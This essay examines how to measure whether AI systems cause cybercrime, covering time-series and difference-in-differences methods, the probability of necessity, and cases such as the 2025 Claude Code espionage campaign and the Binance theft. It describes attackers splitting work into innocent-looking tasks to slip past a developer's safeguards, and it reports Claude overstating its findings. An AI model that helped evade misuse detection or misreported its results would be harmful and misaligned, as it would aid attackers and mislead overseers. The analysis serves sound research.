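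Other counts also disagree. In its *Q3 2023 Phishing and Malware Report*, the security company Vade reported a 173 per cent increase in phishing for the quarter in which APWG recorded a 22 per cent fall. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* shows a 20 per cent fall at about that time, from 462,293 attacks in May–July 2023 to 368,377 in August–October.

Counts of phishing attacks still disagree for the years in which AI use spread. The Cybercrime Information Center counted 1,028,332 attacks between February and April 2026, more than twice its figure for the middle of 2023. APWG's annual total fell from almost 5 million in 2023 to 3.76 million in 2024, and was 3.8 million in 2025 (APWG, 2026). Phishing can therefore appear to have risen or fallen since ChatGPT's release, depending on which series is used.

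### Ransomware "linked" to AI

In ransomware attacks, criminals lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) reported a figure from a survey by the security company Semperis. According to Pogorelec's *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (2026), the survey covered 1,200 IT and security professionals, all at organisations that had suffered a successful ransomware attack.

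Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) uses a very broad meaning of "linked" to AI. It says that 84 per cent of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". It also reports that 40 per cent of respondents had suffered an AI-based attack and that 44 per cent said attackers had exploited the organisation's own AI systems. Those two figures add up to 84, though Semperis does not say that it added them. Someone who takes over a company's AI assistant may not have used a model to do it, so restricting attackers' access to models would not necessarily prevent such attacks.

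The respondents also had to judge whether AI was involved, although victims rarely see an attacker's tools. The survey left out failed attacks, so a share of 84 per cent among successful attacks may mean only that about 84 per cent of attackers use AI, as in the earlier example of a thousand attackers.

Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) says that 65 per cent of victims "confirmed" that AI had made the attack more effective. But victims can't know how effective the attack would have been without AI.

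Total numbers are more informative than shares. The security company Malwarebytes found that ransomware attacks rose by 8 per cent in 2025 and that people still carried out most intrusions manually (TechCentral.ie, *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025*, 2026). Another company, CrowdStrike, said that AI-enabled attacks of all kinds had nearly doubled in a year (Palmer, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, 2026).

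AI-enabled attacks can rise much faster than total attacks if existing attackers start using AI. Suppose there were 1,000 attacks in one year, 100 of them with AI, and 1,080 the next year, 200 of them with AI. AI-enabled attacks would have doubled, but total attacks would have risen by only 80. Unless attacks would otherwise have declined, AI could have caused at most those 80 additional attacks.

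Some details also fit poorly with the idea that AI was already transforming ransomware. Semperis found that 59 per cent of victims paid a ransom, down from 69 per cent a year earlier and 78 per cent in 2024. In a survey of 2,158 victims commissioned by Sophos (2026), the share of attacks that began with an exploited software flaw fell from 32 to 18 per cent, although finding flaws is one of the things AI does best. The number of such attacks could still have risen if other kinds grew faster. *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* (Coker, 2026) reports that as late as November 2026, Bob McArdle of the security company TrendAI still expected AI's main effect on ransomware to come in the following year, after a "stagnant" few years.

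### An interrupted time series

Comparing total attacks before and after a model's release doesn't account for the possibility that attacks were already increasing. An interrupted time series fits a trend to the data from before the release and projects it forward to estimate what would have happened without the release. The estimated effect is the difference between this projection and the actual figures.

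Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, applied the method to ChatGPT. Their equation is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × Timeₜ + β₂ × Afterₜ + β₃ × Sinceₜ + εₜ

where

- Yₜ is the number of reports of malicious activity in week t,
- Timeₜ is the number of weeks since the study period began,
- Afterₜ is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 from then on,
- Sinceₜ is the number of weeks since the release (0 before it), and
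- εₜ is the error, the part of that week's figure that the rest of the equation does not explain.

The regression estimates the starting level (β₀), the weekly trend before the release (β₁), the immediate jump at the release (β₂), and the change in the weekly trend afterwards (β₃). The estimated effect of ChatGPT in any later week is therefore β₂ + β₃ × Sinceₜ.

Luu and Samuel used two datasets. The first came from AbuseIPDB, a website where network administrators report internet addresses that have attacked or spammed them. From archived copies of the site, they recovered counts of about 464 million reported addresses between January 2022 and October 2023. The second was Chainabuse's collection of cryptocurrency scam reports from January 2021 to October 2023.

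| | Malicious addresses per week | Cryptocurrency scams per week |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Starting level (β₀) | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| Weekly trend before release (β₁) | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Jump at release (β₂) | +1,120,000 | +722 |
| Change in weekly trend (β₃) | −16,670 | +10.2 |

By the week of the release, 48 weeks into the AbuseIPDB data, the earlier trend had reached about 4.6 million addresses. The jump of 1.12 million addresses (95 per cent confidence interval 625,000 to 1.61 million) is 24 per cent of that.

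The estimated effect then shrinks by 16,670 each week. Luu and Samuel call this decrease trivial compared with the jump, but by the end of the data, 48 weeks after the release, it adds up to 800,000 of the original 1.12 million. If the decline continued, the whole effect would disappear after 67 weeks, but the decline is not statistically significant (P = 0.079). Luu and Samuel suggest that people became more alert to AI scams and that security software improved. The effect would also shrink if something temporary and unrelated to ChatGPT had caused the jump.

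A basic regression assumes that each week's error is independent of the last. If the errors are related, for example because a network of hijacked computers stays active for a month, the results look more precise than they are. Luu and Samuel therefore fitted a second model in which part of each week's error carries over to the next. The jump was still significant, with an interval from 518,000 to 1.72 million. Neither the earlier trend nor the change in it was distinguishable from zero, so it is unclear whether the effect faded, persisted or grew.

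### Can a jump on release day be ChatGPT's doing?

ChatGPT is unlikely to have raised malicious activity by a quarter on the day it was released, because criminals would first have had to hear about it, work out how to use it, and launch attacks with it. Gradual adoption would mainly have made the trend steeper after the release, but the slope of the fitted trend decreases instead.

The equation can, however, make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose reports hold steady at 100 a week until the release, climb by five a week for eight weeks, and then stay at 140 for the rest of a 48-week period. Reports don't jump on release day, but the regression estimates an immediate jump of about 27 because it fits a single straight line to all the data after the release. Luu and Samuel's result is therefore better evidence of higher reports in the months after the release than of a rise on the day itself.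 Criminals could have adopted ChatGPT over the winter, or something else could have changed that winter or shortly before the release.

One way to check is to rerun the regression as if ChatGPT had come out in September 2022 or February 2023. If a false date fits the data as well as the true one, the data give no particular reason to blame ChatGPT.

The increase could have several other explanations. Companies can set their security systems to report to AbuseIPDB automatically, so a few large new contributors could raise the count without any change in attacks. Luu and Samuel also include web scraping, the automated copying of web pages, among the activities they expected to increase. Companies scrape the web to collect training data for AI models, so some of the increase might be due to the AI boom even if no criminal had used a chatbot.

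The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX may also explain the jump in reports of cryptocurrency scams. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release. Its customers were desperate to recover their money, which made them good targets for scammers, and the publicity may also have led more people to report scams. The estimated jump was about 76 per cent of the level the earlier trend had reached. After Luu and Samuel allowed for the price of Bitcoin and for errors that carry over from week to week, the jump was 700 reports, with an interval from 58 to 1,342, and the change in trend was no longer significant. Controlling for the price of Bitcoin doesn't account for any scams aimed at FTX's customers. The regression may also have used only some of the reports, because its coefficients imply about 163,000 over the whole period, while Luu and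 Samuel say they collected 281,115.

Luu and Samuel warn that other factors could explain their results and that readers should be cautious about inferring causation. They note that adding a control series can strengthen this kind of study, but neither of their analyses has one.

### What a control series would add

A control series records something that the same outside events would affect but AI would not. If AbuseIPDB gained new contributors, for example, they would report more of everything. Comparing the changes in the two series is the idea behind difference-in-differences:

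effect = (A after − A before) − (C after − C before)

Here A is the outcome that AI might affect and C is the control. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI the two would have changed by the same amount.

Suppose weekly reports of phishing messages, which a chatbot can write, rise from 100,000 to 150,000 after a release. Over the same period, reports of automated password guessing, which criminals have done for years with simple scripts and still do without using the chatbot, rise by 40 per cent, from 200,000 to 280,000. If phishing would have grown at the same rate without the chatbot, it would have reached 140,000, so the chatbot accounts for only 10,000 of the 50,000 additional weekly reports. A study of phishing alone would attribute all 50,000 to the chatbot.

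In this example, the choice of scale decides whether AI looks harmful or helpful. If both series would have grown by the same number of reports without the chatbot, instead of by the same percentage, phishing would have reached 180,000 reports, and the chatbot appears to have prevented 30,000. Researchers can check which assumption fits earlier years better, and they should choose one before they see the result.

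### How criminals used the models

If ChatGPT had increased attacks by a quarter, many criminals must have been using it, and researchers can look directly for evidence of that use. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, spanning more than 15 years. They combined large-scale data analysis with qualitative research, focusing on the underground forum community and excluding government hackers and serious organised crime.

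Hughes and colleagues found a lot of interest in AI but little disruption. Beginners got less from "vibe coding", which means describing a program to a chatbot and running the code it writes, than from the ready-made scripts already circulating on the forums. The people who benefited were mostly skilled already, and they used AI much as legitimate programmers do, to check for errors and avoid looking things up. AI had its largest effects in businesses that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search rankings, running fake social media accounts and some romance scams. The researchers also saw encouraging signs that developers' safeguards were limiting new harms.

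Their explanation is that a lack of technical skill did not hold most of these criminals back. Someone who wants to attack a website can rent the service from a specialist. The difficult parts are tedious tasks such as dealing with customers and turning stolen data into money without getting caught, and a chatbot that teaches hacking helps little with those. Newcomers also join the forums for company and status, which a chatbot can't replace.

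Forum posts are evidence of how AI might cause harm, but they are not a count of victims, so they do not measure how much harm there is. They may also miss the most successful users, who have good reason to hide a profitable new method from competitors. Still, this evidence makes a sudden AI-driven surge in late 2022 less plausible, because a change that large should have been clearly visible in the forums.

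The study may already be out of date. Hughes and colleagues had found little sign of a more disruptive possibility, a "cybercrime-gang-in-a-box" that would let one person automate the work of a whole group. They also thought that scenarios in which AI systems break out and hack other computers seemed like science fiction. A few months later, agents from an OpenAI test reached Hugging Face's systems, and by the autumn criminals were using AI agents to run much of an attack. Hughes and colleagues also argued that criminals rarely invent technology and usually repurpose what companies and researchers have built. That argument has held up well, since the autumn's attackers got their tools this way.

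### The autumn of 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model carry out an attack step by step. Security professionals had developed these frameworks to test their clients' defences. Attackers ran them with cheap open models, or bought access to other models from illegal resellers. The NCSC said that the most prominent framework was Artex.

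The NCSC also said that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that the frameworks gave a typical attacker no new capability. The frameworks did offer speed, low cost and persistence. They search exhaustively and can find in minutes a forgotten password key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

These remarks are compatible with a large increase in harm. For example, a criminal might probe 100 organisations a month and break into 2 per cent of them, or two. With an AI agent less skilled than he is, he might probe 1,000 and break into 1 per cent. His success rate would halve, but he would break into ten organisations a month. A test of whether AI enables previously impossible attacks would find no effect, and a comparison of success rates per attempt would make AI appear to reduce attackers' effectiveness.

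Like CrowdStrike's figure, the NCSC's announcement does not show how much total attacks increased, because existing criminals may have switched tools. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The reports cover breaches made with any tools, so switching tools would not by itself raise their number. But they do not identify which breaches involved AI, although observers suspect that many did.

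### Bradford Hill's viewpoints

*The Environment and Disease* (1965), by the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, suggests nine things to consider when judging causes without an experiment: strength, consistency, specificity, timing, dose and response, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy. Hill thought that none of them could settle the matter alone, but they are a good way to find weak points in the argument that AI caused the autumn's attacks.

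Timing can rule out a cause, because a cause must come before its effect. The sequence here is more believable than it was in 2022. Capable open models and attack frameworks were available before the NCSC noticed the rise, and criminals had some time to adopt them. But some forms of cybercrime were already growing earlier in the year. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports 425,808 attacks in June, a third more than in May and the highest for any month since April 2023. The Cybercrime Information Center received 43 per cent more phishing reports between May and July than in the previous three months. Phishing and automated break-ins are different crimes, so these figures don't refute the NCSC, but they do suggest that some of what got worse in 2026 began before September.

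If reports in Japan kept arriving at the same pace, October's total would be about eight times the monthly figure in the spring. Hill gave weight to strong associations because a confounder would have to be at least as strong to explain them. A slightly greater willingness to report breaches can't explain an eightfold rise, but a single attack on a company that stores data for hundreds of others might, if each of them has to file its own report. An investigator could check this by counting incidents instead of reports.

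Much less is known about the dose-response relationship, or whether attacks increased most where criminals used AI frameworks most. If the frameworks caused the rise, attacks should also have increased more at organisations with exposed keys and unpatched systems than at well-defended ones, because the NCSC says that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Insurers and security companies that record both their clients' defences and their breaches could test this. But a general increase in criminal activity might also hit weak organisations hardest, so the pattern would be more convincing if it did not exist before the frameworks.

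The evidence is moderately consistent across countries. In addition to the British and Japanese evidence, there is an FBI warning that both criminals and government-backed groups were using Artex. The agencies observe different victims, but their reports are not fully independent, because they read one another's warnings and an investigator who has just read about Artex is more likely to look for it.

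The mechanism is plausible, and the trial with penetration testers described earlier supports it. Few arguments from trends have such experimental support, though the trial can't show how large the increase in real attacks is.

The rival explanations mostly concern which attacks get detected. According to the NCSC, the frameworks are "noisy" and easy to detect. Defenders therefore catch a larger share of AI-assisted attacks than of quiet manual ones, so a shift from manual to AI-assisted attacks would raise the number detected even if the total stayed the same. A single group can also affect the figures. Fortra, an APWG member, saw an 88 per cent increase in one kind of email fraud in the second quarter of 2026, much of it by one gang that sends fake invoices for executive coaching.

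AI probably contributed to the autumn's attacks. Investigators identified the AI tools attackers used, those tools plausibly make attacks cheaper, and at least one count of all breaches rose sharply. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence that ChatGPT contributed to attacks after its release in 2022. But it doesn't show how many attacks would have happened without AI, which an official would need to know to estimate how much harm a restriction might prevent.

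### Designs that would do better

Researchers can separate AI's effect from other changes more convincingly when some people get access earlier than others. Suppose a developer chose 500 of 1,000 eligible companies by lottery to receive a defensive security model in March, and gave it to the rest in September. If the first group suffered fewer breaches between March and September, the difference could not be explained by better-run companies adopting the model sooner. Developers that already release cyber models in stages could do this fairly easily. The experiment would measure how much the model helps defenders, which officials otherwise have to guess when they weigh the downsides of a restriction.

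Developers cannot randomly assign criminals access to a model, so studies of harm have to use differences in access that arose for other reasons. For example, a model might become available in one country several months before another. Researchers would then compare attacks in countries that had just received access with attacks in countries that did not have it yet. They should not use the early countries as controls for the late ones, because attacks in the early countries may still be increasing as criminals learn to use the model.

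Cybercrime is unusually difficult to study by comparing countries. An attacker in one country can hit victims in another through hijacked computers in a third, so the number of victims in a country may be a poor measure of attackers' access to models. Comparing languages could partly solve this problem. If models became fluent in Finnish later than in Spanish, phishing in Finnish should have increased later too. Most Finnish speakers live in Finland, so victims would be easy to locate wherever the criminals were. Models' fluency should also increase phishing more in languages that few criminals speak, which would provide a test of dose and response.

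Regional bans create similar comparisons, though people find ways around them. Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to block ChatGPT there in the spring of 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in other European countries. Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while Italians' use of tools for evading internet blocks rose. The study measured only legitimate work, but criminals presumably evade a block at least as quickly as programmers do. If so, a regional ban makes access differ between countries only briefly. The shutdown of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 allows no comparison between countries because the company switched them off everywhere.

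An easier improvement is to check outcomes that AI should not affect. Privacy regulators also receive reports of lost laptops and letters sent to the wrong address. If these reports had also jumped in Japan in October 2026, the most likely explanation would be a change in reporting. If they had stayed level while break-ins multiplied, that explanation would be much weaker. The check would still not distinguish AI from other causes that affect only break-ins, such as the discovery of a serious flaw in widely used software. To distinguish AI from such a flaw, an investigator would have to compare break-ins that exploited the flaw with those that did not.

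## Tracing a particular harm to an AI system

Even a perfect comparison of break-in rates would not reveal which break-ins AI caused. Police, insurers and victims want to know about particular attacks, and so do officials who must decide whether a serious incident is a reason to restrict a model. Accounts of such incidents tend to run together three findings:

1. Someone used a model in the course of the attack.
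2. The model contributed, meaning that something it produced helped to bring about the harm.
3. The harm would not have happened without the model.

Suppose a thief asks a chatbot to write a program that copies a company's customer database. If the thief discards that program and uses one from a hacking forum instead, the thief used the chatbot, but it contributed nothing to the theft. If the thief runs the chatbot's program, the chatbot contributed, but the theft might still have happened without it, because the forum's program would have worked too.

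After a theft, chat records can establish that someone used a model, and comparing them with the victim's records can often establish that the model contributed. But no record shows what the thief would have done without the model, which an official needs to know to judge whether restricting it would have prevented the theft.

### The probability of necessity

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a harm which occurred with AI access would not have occurred without it. In the notation of potential outcomes, it is

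PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Among people who had access to an AI system and succeeded, the probability of necessity is the share who would have failed without access. Researchers can calculate it from success rates with and without access if there is no confounding and access never prevents a success.

Suppose 10 in 100 attackers succeed with access and 4 in 100 succeed without it. With no confounding, the two groups are alike, so 4 of the 100 attackers with access would have succeeded anyway. If access never spoils an attack, those 4 are among the 10 who did succeed. The other 6 needed the model, so PN is 60 per cent. In general, if RR is the success rate with access divided by the rate without it,

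PN = (RR − 1) / RR

Here RR is 2.5, and 1.5/2.5 is again 60 per cent.

Active Site's laboratory trial produced a pooled ratio of 1.42, which gives a PN of about 30 per cent. If a novice with a mid-2025 model succeeded at a typical task like those in the trial, there was roughly a 30 per cent chance that the novice would have failed with only the internet. The upper end of the trial's interval, 2.62, gives a PN of 62 per cent. The lower end, 0.74, gives a negative number, which cannot be a probability. A ratio below 1 would mean that access prevented more successes than it caused, which violates the formula's assumption.

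Confounding can make the formula badly wrong. In the first table of a thousand attackers, AI users succeeded 20 per cent of the time and non-users 7.5 per cent, only because more of the users were skilled. The formula would give a PN of 62.5 per cent even though the model helped nobody.

The answer also depends on what investigators know about the attacker. In the second table, AI raised skilled attackers' success rate from 30 to 40 per cent and unskilled attackers' from 5 to 15 per cent. PN is 25 per cent for a skilled attacker and 67 per cent for an unskilled one. An investigator who knows only that the attacker used AI should estimate PN at 40 per cent, the average over all successful attackers who used AI, and revise that estimate after learning the attacker's skill level.

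If a model sometimes ruins attacks that would have worked, the formula gives only a minimum for PN. If bad advice from the model had ruined all 4 of the attacks that would have succeeded without it in the example above, all 10 successes would have needed the model, and PN would be 100 per cent instead of 60. This is a realistic possibility, because models gave bad advice to many participants in the laboratory trial. An investigator who cannot rule this out should report a range.

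### When several tools would have worked

Suppose an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of success without AI and a 10 per cent chance with model A, model B or both. Without A, the attacker would use B and do just as well, so the risk ratio (RR) for A is 1 and its probability of necessity (PN) is zero. The same is true of B. But the RR for having at least one model, compared with having neither, is 5, which gives a PN of 80 per cent. If the attack succeeded, each developer could truthfully say that it would have happened without its model, even though it probably would not have happened without AI.

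The formula fails here only if someone expects it to divide responsibility between the models. As with the asbestos mines described earlier, removing one cause would not prevent the harm, so investigators have to specify which tools they are assuming were unavailable. They should also report separately which tools contributed. If the attacker used A and never opened B, A contributed to the harm and B did not, although neither was necessary.

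PN also depends on how precisely investigators describe the harm. Someone who used AI to break into a company in March might have managed it without AI in June. If so, AI was necessary for a break-in in March, but not for a break-in at some point that year.

Speed can determine how much damage a theft does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. In one case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens belonging to over 40 corporate customers. This took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Nobody observed the same thieves working without AI, so any estimate of the uplift depends on assumptions about how they would have done. As a hypothetical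 example, if people would have needed two weeks and the provider would have stopped them after one, AI was necessary for roughly half the theft.

### Hundreds of banned accounts

Developers have the most direct evidence of how attackers use hosted models, because they can read the conversations. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

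Most of these 832 users wanted help preparing for attacks. Two-thirds used Anthropic's model, Claude, to develop malicious software, while only 54 users used it to move between machines inside a network. Those 54 had above-average risk scores, which suggests that the most worrying users relied on the model both before and during attacks.

The sample cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm, which is the number of harms divided by the number of people who could have caused them, because it contains neither figure. It leaves out legitimate users who made similar requests, attackers whom Anthropic did not catch, and attackers who used other tools. It also leaves out many of the accounts that Anthropic banned, because Guru and colleagues chose only those with enough detail to classify.

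For example, 560 of the accounts used Claude to develop malicious software. If 5,600 users in total had asked for similar code, one in ten would have been an attacker. If 560,000 had asked, one in a thousand would have been. The banned accounts would look the same in both cases, but blocking such requests would affect far more legitimate users in the second.

A high risk score does not show that harm occurred either. Each score adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so someone who builds working malware can score high without any known victim. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that defenders would notice such people early, and they warn that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

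In the study, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Better detection could produce such a rise even if attackers had not changed. Suppose there were 1,200 attackers in each half-year, 400 of them medium risk or higher. If Anthropic caught 30 per cent of all attackers in the first half, its sample would include 120 from the riskier group and 240 others, making the riskier share 33 per cent. If it caught 75 per cent of the riskier group in the second half, but still 30 per cent of the rest, the sample would include 300 and 240, making the riskier share 56 per cent.

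Guru and colleagues acknowledge that detection may explain part of the rise, but point out that users increasingly asked for help with tasks that attackers perform after getting into a network, such as listing its accounts. This is some evidence of a real change, although a detection system that had become better at spotting such requests would also find more of them.

Selection can also distort comparisons within the sample. Guru and colleagues found that technical skill was only weakly correlated (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, and concluded that the users who got the most from AI were not necessarily the most skilled. But skilled attackers may be better at hiding their most dangerous work. If so, the sample is missing those cases, and skill matters more among attackers in general than it appears to in the sample.

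Anthropic's longer case studies are even less representative. The company wrote in its September 2026 report that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. They help defenders by showing what some attackers have managed to do with AI, but counting them would not show how often such misuse happens.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

One attacker in the sample, a Chinese state-sponsored group, got the maximum risk score of 100. It had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly thirty organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group's human operators chose the targets, and their software divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave these to separate copies of Claude, so that each request looked legitimate on its own. In one example, Claude worked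 for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in.

Anthropic inferred that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work from the number, speed and pattern of its requests. At the busiest times there were several operations a second, too many for a person to have directed each one.

That percentage is a share of the work, not the probability that the attack needed AI. The human operators did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, but no break-in went ahead until one of them approved it. AI could also do 90 per cent of a job that people would otherwise have done themselves. The group had ample resources and relied overwhelmingly on publicly available hacking tools, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. The group could plausibly have broken into a few organisations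 without AI, though it would have needed many more people to attack thirty at the same speed. AI therefore probably mattered more to the scale of the campaign than to any single break-in.

Claude may also have slowed the group at times. It often overstated its findings, and it reported obtaining passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time that automation had saved.

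Several security specialists disputed Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Other critics complained that Anthropic's report gave defenders little they could use. It included none of the internet addresses or file fingerprints that would have let outsiders look for the same attackers in their own records. The Stack quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

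Tentler's objection has since become much weaker. The penetration testers described earlier got real help from a coding agent in a controlled trial, and by late 2026 criminals were running similar attacks with software that anyone could download. Even at the time, according to CyberScoop, researchers at New York University had used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Their work makes Anthropic's account more believable, but it also suggests that the group could have used another company's model, which makes it less likely that the group needed Claude.

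The complaint about missing evidence is harder to answer. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that he could not reveal everything that had pointed the company towards China. This secrecy may be justified, but it means outsiders have to trust Anthropic about who the attackers were and how much Claude did. LeCun's accusation about motive is a reason to want an independent check of the records, but it does not show that the account is false.

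### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The next day, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reported one expert's view that the theft signalled a coming wave of AI attacks. On 2 November, Constantin (2026) published a news story headlined *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*. The story itself explained that nobody had confirmed this and that security experts had inferred it from the complexity and precision of recent attacks. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, then said that AI was making hacking "so much easier", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026).

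Binance published its initial findings on 3 November. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reports that the attack began in June, when an employee who worked on Binance's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a tool the hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the employee's computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September, another engineer interviewed for a job at a fictitious company and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines. Nine days later, they used one of those machines to start the theft. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

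The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore. He argued that the only novelty in the attack was Binance's internal AI tool, not any use of AI by the attacker. The other steps were a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and overly broad permissions, and he said "None of it required a model".

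The hackers used an AI system, and it seems to have contributed by helping them reach the wallet developers. It is unknown whether they needed it, since they already controlled an engineer's computer inside the company and might have found another route. Segal judged that the other steps did not require a model, but the hackers may still have used one, for instance to write the fake job advertisement. He also sells a product that detects suspicious activity on video calls, so he has some interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, though his list of steps largely matches Binance's account.

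The Binance case is poor evidence for restricting who can use commercial models. According to the public account, the AI tool belonged to the victim, and the hackers reached it through an employee's computer. Tighter controls on what the tool could do inside Binance might have helped, but a model developer checking the user's identity would have seen only a legitimate corporate customer.

### Inferring AI use from the outside

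Investigators without access to the attackers' conversations with an AI system have to infer AI use from the code, the speed of the attack, and the servers and accounts behind it.

Code written by a model may have unusually tidy comments on every step, or call functions that do not exist. But many legitimate programmers now write code with AI, and attackers copy their programs. An attacker whose tool has these features may therefore have taken it from a public collection without using AI themselves.

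Speed is good evidence of automation, but hackers were automating attacks with ordinary scripts long before language models. Anthropic could attribute several operations a second to Claude because it had Claude's records. A victim seeing the same traffic would have needed other evidence, such as signs that the attacker was adapting to unexpected results.

Investigators can learn more from servers and accounts. An attacker may leave instructions to a model on a server, or malicious software may contact a model's developer directly. Investigators can also recognise known attack frameworks. According to Martin, the Artex framework was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October 2026. But recognising a framework does not identify the model, because attackers can run the same framework with different models.

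An attack's sophistication is the weakest sign that AI was involved, because a group can also improve by hiring better people or preparing for longer. In April 2026, hackers stole almost $600 million in two cryptocurrency thefts. The Miami Herald reported that Nick Carlsen of the investigation firm TRM Labs thought the leap in sophistication made it highly likely that they had help from AI. TRM Labs also described recent attacks that involved weeks of manipulating the victims, and researchers suspected that the hackers had met some of the victims in person.

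AI has also made an attack's sophistication less useful for identifying the attacker. Investigators used to associate complicated operations with governments, but Anthropic says this is no longer reliable, because individuals can now run campaigns that until recently required many skilled people. One Russian espionage group had AI agents rebuild its malicious software whenever security products detected it. Investigators often link attacks by finding the same code in each, which is harder when the code keeps changing.

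Nobody appears to have measured how often inferences of AI use are wrong. The error rate would depend on how common AI use is and how reliable the signs are. Suppose a sign appears in 80 per cent of attacks with AI and 20 per cent of attacks without it. If 30 in every 100 attacks involve AI, the sign will appear in 24 of those and in 14 of the other 70. An investigator who attributes all 38 to AI will be wrong 37 per cent of the time. If 80 in every 100 attacks involve AI, the same method will be wrong only 6 per cent of the time. But when AI use is that common, as in the earlier example of a thousand attackers, finding that an attacker used AI would be little evidence that it caused the harm.

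Researchers could measure the error rate by giving investigators records of attacks whose origin is known. The trial with penetration testers would be a good source, because only half of them had an AI agent. Investigators would see only what a victim would see and guess which testers had used the agent. They would probably do worse on real attackers who try to hide their methods.

### What guns and pathogens leave behind

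Investigators have more physical evidence connecting a harm to its source when the source is a gun, chemical or pathogen than when it is an AI system. A gun leaves marks on a bullet, and test-firing the same gun produces similar marks for comparison. A chemical may contain impurities from the way someone made it. Mutations in a pathogen's genome may link it to a particular laboratory's stock. None of these methods is infallible.

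Harm is hard to trace to a model's advice or code because the same instructions might have come from a search engine, a textbook or another model. Even if a program on a victim's computer exactly matches one in a chat transcript, both may be copies of something on a public website.

| | Evidence at the scene | Records of supply or use | Repeating the event |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Gun | Marks on bullets | Sellers, sometimes a state register | Test-fire the gun |
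| Chemical | Impurities | Manufacturers and sellers | Make it again and compare |
| Pathogen | Mutations | Laboratories | Compare it with stored samples |
| Hosted model | Text, code or actions | Developer has the transcripts | Possible while the same version exists |
| Open-weight model | Text, code or actions | At most, files on the user's machine | Possible, but the prompts may be lost |

Hosted models can leave better records than a gun seller has. A transcript can show what someone asked, what the model replied and when. If the model acted as an agent, the transcript can also show each command it ran. But a transcript does not show whether the user already knew the answer or later followed the advice. The developer also controls the transcript and may have reasons to keep it private.

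An open-weight model sends no transcript to its developer. If police seize the attacker's computer, they may find conversations on it, unless the attacker deleted them or never saved them. A log of all downloads would not help much, since people can pass copies to one another.

Attackers can also make the records of hosted models less useful. The 2025 group split its work into innocent-looking tasks, and another group could send similar tasks to several companies. If six steps of an attack went to three developers, each might see only two and have too little evidence to recognise an attack. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the 2025 group's use of Claude.

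Tracing is also harder when access is resold or stolen, because the account holder may be another victim. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The transcripts would have led investigators to that company. They would still have been good evidence of what the model did, so investigators might have been able to establish that the model contributed to the attacks without knowing who was using it.

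Asking a model an attacker's question again may not reproduce the answer the attacker received, because most models generate text partly at random. The same question can produce useful instructions one time and a refusal the next. Investigators can ask it a hundred times and count the useful answers, but they need the same version of the model, with the same safeguards and surrounding software. Developers often update or withdraw hosted models. Open-weight models remain available, but investigators may not know what the attacker asked or how they had modified the model.

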